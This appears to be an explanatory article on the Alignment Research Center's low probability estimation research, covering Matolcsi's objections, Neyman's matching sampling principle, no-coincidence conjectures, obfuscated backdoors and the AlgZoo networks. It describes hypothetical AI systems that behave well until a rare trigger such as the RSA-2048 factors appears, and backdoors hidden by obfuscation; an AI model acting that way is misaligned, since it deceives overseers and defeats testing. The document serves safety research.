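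Matolcsi worries that training against an unreliable estimate could be dangerous, because it rewards any change that lowers the estimate, whether or not it lowers the real probability. For example, making the distribution more lopsided in the direction that produced the impossible estimate of −1.3 in a million would push the estimate further below zero, even if the real probability was already negligible. In a complicated network, training could move a danger into interactions that the estimator doesn't track. An estimator used for training therefore has to remain accurate on networks that training has changed to score well on it, which is harder than being accurate on networks chosen at random.

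### "Lost in the noise"

Matolcsi's sharpest objection is that some triggers are so rare that even a good estimate would be useless for training. In an old example of Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published the factors, but someone may eventually find them, and the AI can check them by multiplying. It would then know that the document can't be a test from before the discovery.

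If a tester included random guesses at the factors in the test distribution, the chance of a correct guess would be around 10⁻³⁰⁵, because there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right size. Even a perfect estimator would give a catastrophe probability of that order. Computers usually store numbers to at most 16 significant digits, so adding 10⁻³⁰⁵ to an ordinary loss doesn't change it. With an imperfect estimator, the errors in every other part of the calculation would be far larger than this probability. Matolcsi concludes that the training signal would be "lost in the noise" and the AI would probably keep its plan.

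Training on the logarithm of the probability, which is about −700 here and doesn't vanish, would help only if the estimator's relative error stays small at such probabilities. In the random networks, that error had already reached about 100 per cent at much larger probabilities.

Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged the problem and thought it would need more sophisticated versions of low probability estimation, but had no proposed solution. Neyman and Hilton suggest changing the distribution so that the probability is no longer tiny. Neyman writes that ARC needs to be able to describe even some distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. Developers could then train the behaviour out of the model without factorising RSA-2048. Hilton's example is the distribution of all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros, which is easy to define although nobody can produce even one such input.

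The equivalent here would be "documents that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048". On that distribution, the AI's check always succeeds, so the probability of catastrophe is close to 1 and the training signal is strong. We can't draw samples from such a distribution, but a mechanistic estimator could in principle deduce that the check succeeds, because the distribution's definition guarantees it.

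This is a good answer to the problem of the tiny number, but no existing estimator can do this for a trained model. Someone, or some automated search, also has to think of RSA-2048, and the AI could have chosen any of countless other signals. Matolcsi thinks it is very hard to predict which kind of distribution will make a model misbehave when one can't point to a single input that does.

Matolcsi also doubts that low probability estimation can work for more ordinary events. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words as a prompt, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A response could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi sees no way to estimate their total probability. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there.

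According to Matolcsi, ARC usually replies that an estimator can avoid catastrophe if its probabilities are as accurate as the model's own, even if they aren't precise in an absolute sense. This seems easier to achieve for an AI that is waiting for a signal, since the AI also has to estimate how likely the signal is.

After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what this standard means when the model has no estimate of the probability, as with the ten random words. The standard is clearer if the model is planning and has its own estimate of how likely the signal is. But then the task is to extract an estimate that the model may hide, which ARC was already trying to do before it turned to low probability estimation. Matolcsi doesn't see how carrying distributions through the network would help with that, because the estimate is in the model's activations on the one occasion when it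 makes the plan.

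## Can an estimator that obeys the rule always match sampling?

An estimator that obeys the rule can't always match sampling. Suppose a network with 100 input bits returns 1 on every input and nobody has explained why. Sampling gives the right estimate after a single run, but a mechanistic estimator that starts from a default guess of 0 stays close to 0 until it receives an explanation.

In a post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Neyman accepts this drawback because ARC believes that a good enough explanation always exists. The matching sampling principle is a version of that belief, stated as a conjecture about accuracy and computing time.

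### The principle, symbol by symbol

Neyman's first version uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The architecture, meaning the network's layout without its weights |
| θ | The parameters, or weights |
| M_θ | The resulting function, which turns n input bits into a number |
| π | An explanation of the structure of M_θ |
| ε | The tolerance; 1/ε² is the number of runs that sampling would use |
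| G_M | The estimator for architecture M |

The principle states that every architecture M has an estimator G_M with the following property. For all parameters θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G_M(θ, π, ε) takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
2. (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var(M_θ).
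3. G_M is mechanistic.

A single estimator has to work for every possible set of weights. Only the explanation may depend on the weights, and it has to stay the same when the tolerance changes.

With ε = 0.01, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs would take, and its error must be no larger than the typical error of 10,000 random draws. The network that always returns 1 has zero variance, so the estimator has to be exactly right at every tolerance, even at ε = 1, when it has time for only about one run.

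Neyman gives two reasons for keeping the explanation π short. First, ARC wants to learn π alongside the weights, so handling π should take about as much computation as handling the weights. Second, ARC thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain far more structure than its size.

Ordinary sampling meets the first two conditions without using π, because the average of 1/ε² random runs has an expected squared error of exactly ε² · Var(M_θ). Everything new in the principle therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which is undefined.

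The principle is also hard to refute. If an estimator does worse than sampling when given an explanation, Neyman concludes that the explanation was incomplete. A failed attempt therefore can't rule out a better explanation.

### When the explanation contains the answer

Neyman points out a loophole in the first version. The explanation could consist of just the value of E[M_θ(x)], and the estimator could output it. This takes almost no time or space and has no error.

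The estimator has to accept some of its explanation without checking it, even if one might object that repeating a number isn't mechanistic. Suppose a training process tries a million random sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average is high by luck, so an explanation can only assert that the weights are unusual, and the estimator can't verify the assertion. Neyman considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify. The estimator would then need extra time in proportion to the number of weights, a factor of 327,680 for the network with four hidden layers, and Neyman doesn't expect that to be feasible.

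Neyman's repair is to ask a random question that the explanation couldn't anticipate. The network now takes a context c as well as an input x, and the estimator has to find the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

where E_c is an average over contexts and E_x an average over inputs. With 100 bits of context there are about 10³⁰ different answers, far too many to list in an explanation the size of the network. With 10 bits there are only 1,024, and a list of them would easily fit. The repair therefore works only if the contexts greatly outnumber what the explanation can hold.

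The condition averages over contexts because mechanistic estimation may fail on some of them. If c is itself a program that the network runs, it could be as obscure as any program, and π contains nothing about it. The repair rules out memorised answers, but sampling still meets the repaired condition because it can draw random values of x for any context. The principle therefore still needs the word "mechanistic" to exclude sampling.

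The most general case is an architecture that can run any program for up to a million steps, with θ as the program. Neyman argues that an estimator for this architecture would give us one for every other architecture, because θ can describe any network. If c is the program instead, the estimator has to find the structure of each random program without an explanation to help.

### Checking half of 1,024 patterns

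To compare the two methods, consider Neyman's circuit that uses only 10 of its 100 input bits and averages 0.49 by accident. If all 100 bits mattered and the outputs were like coin flips, the average would almost certainly lie within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 0.5, so chance could not explain 0.49. But ten bits have only 1,024 patterns, and the number of heads in 1,024 coin flips typically varies by 16 around 512, so getting 502, an average of 0.49, is unremarkable.

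With time for 512 runs, the estimator checks 512 patterns and counts each of the others as 1/2. If the outputs behave like coin flips, each unchecked pattern is off by 1/2 in a random direction, so

expected squared error = 512 × 0.25 / 1,024² = 0.25/2,048 ≈ 0.00012.

Drawing 512 random inputs, with repeats allowed, gives 0.25/512 ≈ 0.00049, which is four times as large.

Part of this advantage comes from never running the same pattern twice. Someone who knew about the ten bits could sample 512 different patterns and average the results, with an expected squared error of 0.25/1,024. The remaining factor of two comes from the rule, because the estimator counts unchecked patterns as 1/2 instead of assuming they resemble the checked ones.

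The mechanistic estimate has its smallest advantage at exactly this budget. For m runs, the squared error of random draws divided by that of the mechanistic estimate is

1,024² / (m · (1,024 − m)).

This ratio is 17 for 64 runs, falls to 4 for 512 runs and then rises again. Neyman expects many networks to have a range of tolerances like this, where the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling. The principle therefore requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling, although ARC hopes to beat sampling easily on trained networks.

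The guess of 1/2 is only as good as the explanation behind it. If the circuit returned 1 on 80 per cent of the patterns, the mechanistic estimate after 512 checks would be about 0.65, an error of 0.15, while random draws would typically be off by less than 0.02. But 80 per cent differs from 50 per cent by 19 times the typical deviation, so on Neyman's view the difference couldn't be an accident, and the explanation must have left something out.

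### Matching every sampling method

Neyman argues that the principle would nearly imply a match for every sampling method, including better ones such as importance sampling. Take any unbiased method Est, which uses random bits r to estimate the average output of M_θ, and treat the whole method as a new function:

M′_θ(r) = Est(M_θ, r).

The average of M′ over r is the average output of M_θ, and the variance of M′ over r is the sampling method's expected squared error. The principle, applied to M′ with ε = 1, therefore implies that a mechanistic estimate can achieve a squared error no larger than that variance in about the time it takes to run the sampling method once.

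Neyman wrote "almost follows" because the principle allows a different estimator for every architecture, and each sampling method creates a new architecture. The principle therefore doesn't guarantee that one estimator works for all of them.

Removing ε from the principle raises the same problem. A function that averages m runs has variance Var(M_θ)/m, so the case ε = 1 covers every other tolerance, but only if a single estimator works for every m.

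In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano claims that on every problem, mechanistic estimates should improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does.

A commenter who had suggested the name "simple Monte Carlo" replied to Neyman that the benefit comes from exploiting structure, whether or not one samples. The example of the 1,024 patterns partly supports this, since knowing about the ten bits also halves the squared error of sampling. The ban on extrapolation halves it again, but only if whatever remains unexplained behaves like coin flips. If the explanation misses something important, as with the 80 per cent circuit, the ban makes the estimate worse. So the rule improves accuracy only once the explanation is nearly complete, and ARC is betting that it can find explanations that complete.

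### Does every regularity have a reason?

Christiano divides this into two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that people can find such explanations for neural networks with reasonable effort.

The first bet comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose no-coincidence principle holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses the digits of pi as an example. Nobody has proved that each numeral from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of them. But if 11 per cent turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof.

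ARC tried to turn this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Take a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending, and if the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. The chance that none does is

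(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs and the expected number of matches is 1,024. The chance of no match is therefore about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end into n ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable explanation of moderate length. For 99 per cent of random circuits, no explanation should make the program accept. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. ARC considers its 99 per cent version much weaker, because the checker may be wrong about some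 circuits.

An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that return 1 on every input. ARC abandoned it partly because a checker could do well without any explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. The newer property is much harder to test this way, because with n = 100, only about one in 10³⁰ of the relevant inputs to a typical random circuit would reveal a match. ARC can therefore state the conjecture without the word "mechanistic", although it concedes that a cleverer sampling method might make the conjecture trivial.

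The conjecture is that explanations exist for one particular kind of coincidence. It doesn't cover other kinds or provide a way to find the explanations. ARC writes that it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction if the conjecture is false.

Matolcsi found the general principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. While at ARC, Matolcsi and colleagues looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and found a simple heuristic reason for nearly all of them. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s with that many rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but the group found no simple argument for it. ARC was therefore committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that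 everyone has missed a simple explanation, which Matolcsi called an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

Matolcsi also wasn't convinced that two proved results, the Basel problem and Jacobi's four-square theorem, have explanations as simple as their statements. Such cases are hard to settle without a formal language for heuristic arguments, which nobody has created.

When asked in 2026 what supports the matching sampling principle, Hilton cited examples where it seems to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples and more abstract philosophical reasoning. The examples may be unrepresentative, because mathematicians choose which phenomena to study, and those that can be explained are more likely to become famous. Training, however, selects networks for low loss, whether or not anyone could explain them.

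### Can anyone find the reason?

Even if an explanation exists, it could be practically impossible to recover from a network's weights. In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Winer points to program obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Most cryptographers believe that a form called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. This is weaker than Winer's description of it as hiding everything except input-output behaviour.

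Even that is enough to hide a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret input triggers. Suppose a program stretches its 128-bit input into 256 scrambled bits and misbehaves if the result equals a stored number y. If someone picked y at random, almost certainly no input matches it. The program then behaves exactly like one with no check, and obfuscation hides the difference. If someone instead computed y from a secret input, the backdoor works. But with a good scrambling function, nobody can feasibly tell such a y from a random one, so they can't tell the obfuscated program with a working backdoor from the harmless one either.

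This backdoor doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, because a random input triggers it with a probability of only 2⁻¹²⁸, so sampling would miss it too. An obfuscated program that always returns 1 is a greater threat to the principle. Sampling gives the answer in one run, while analysing the finished code may reveal nothing useful. The program does have a short explanation, which consists of the original program and the random bits used to obfuscate it. Someone who watched the obfuscation would have this explanation, but there may be no feasible way to recover it from the finished code alone.

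ARC therefore plans to record structure in networks as it forms during training. Neyman calls the corresponding conjecture the "train and explain" version. A training procedure T turns a random seed s into weights, and the seed fixes both the starting weights and the choice of training examples. The conjecture says that every T has an explaining procedure E that turns the same seed into an explanation, in at most a fixed multiple of T's running time. The error condition then averages over seeds as well as contexts. If E took exactly as long as T, training and explaining a network would take twice as long as training alone, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

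Wu and colleagues extend the conjecture from sampling to every estimation procedure, on the condition that the estimator has access to the training process or whatever other process selected the parameters. They call the extended conjecture bold. If it is true, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

The proviso also limits who could use the method. Anyone who downloads a finished model has the weights but usually no record of how they changed during training. Matolcsi considered a company that keeps adapting a base model it trained in 2024, whose early training ARC couldn't have watched, and thought this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

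Even with full access to training, nobody knows what form the explanation should take. ARC's best guess is some kind of compression, because structure in a set of weights should make a shorter description possible. Neyman proposes building an estimator for weights that can't be compressed efficiently, then supplying a compressed version of any weights that can be.

Winer uses the game-playing network AlphaZero to show the difficulty. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a very short program describes the network completely. But running that program means repeating all of the training. Winer suggests that the explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Winer says many of these ideas are "half-baked" because ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

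Christiano thinks this second bet has a less than even chance of succeeding. The hope is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, so if gradient descent can find a complicated behaviour, a similar search can find its explanation. Christiano takes some encouragement from mathematics, where people have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. But those phenomena were small enough for people to study, and the bet is about how much more work it takes to explain much larger ones.

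### Tests on trained networks

ARC's successes on random networks don't test this bet, because random weights contain no learned structure to explain. In 2025, Neyman reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second set of weights is trained and the first is random. Because cumulant propagation can fail on trained weights, ARC's solution uses the explanation to store the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and the estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from them. At the time, ARC could do this quickly enough only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

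In January 2026 ARC released a collection of small networks that have 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained. *AlgZoo* describes three recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A recurrent network reads the numbers one at a time and updates its hidden neurons with the same weights at every step. The task is to estimate each network's accuracy on random Gaussian numbers.

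| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not competitive with sampling |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC showed that the ten-parameter network divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges, and in each one it multiplies the two numbers by weights and compares the results. In four wedges, the weights always lead to the right answer. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2,048), or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

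ARC's stricter test of understanding, called surprise accounting, adds up the bits of unexpected information an explanation relies on and any surprise that remains. For the ten-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training put into it, and it is plausible that this network meets that standard.

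Going through the wedges one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for meaningful quantities inside it and found that some neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. These findings accounted for 5 of the 16 hidden neurons. Most of the others have many more connections, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis moves to more complicated neurons.

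They learned enough to build a better network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99 per cent accuracy, but not enough to estimate the original network's accuracy in a way that was competitive with sampling. The crudest mechanistic estimate is 10 per cent, because the network chooses between ten positions. That estimate has a squared error of 0.73, while an estimate from a single random run has an expected squared error of 0.045.

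ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network. Since one estimate could be close by luck, entrants can add noise to the weights and measure the average error over many altered versions. ARC would regard success on most of the larger models in the collection as a major breakthrough. About six months later, Hilton called the progress "fairly marginal". Hilton also said that trained networks are awkward for a public contest because entrants could use a lot of computation beforehand to fit a formula that predicts average outputs from weights, which would be hard to beat with a mechanistic method.

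In August 2026 Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC had already analysed the ten-parameter network by hand, so he presumably meant explaining them with methods that could scale to large models. Christiano is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

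A commenter replied that a new tool had calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure from sampling. Such close agreement is a reason for doubt, because a sample average would normally need around a hundred billion runs to be accurate to six decimal places. The two figures more likely come from the same inputs, in which case the tool sorted errors it had already observed rather than predicting them.

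Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, and handling real-world data. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, while he put it at about zero. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months, between February and August 2027.
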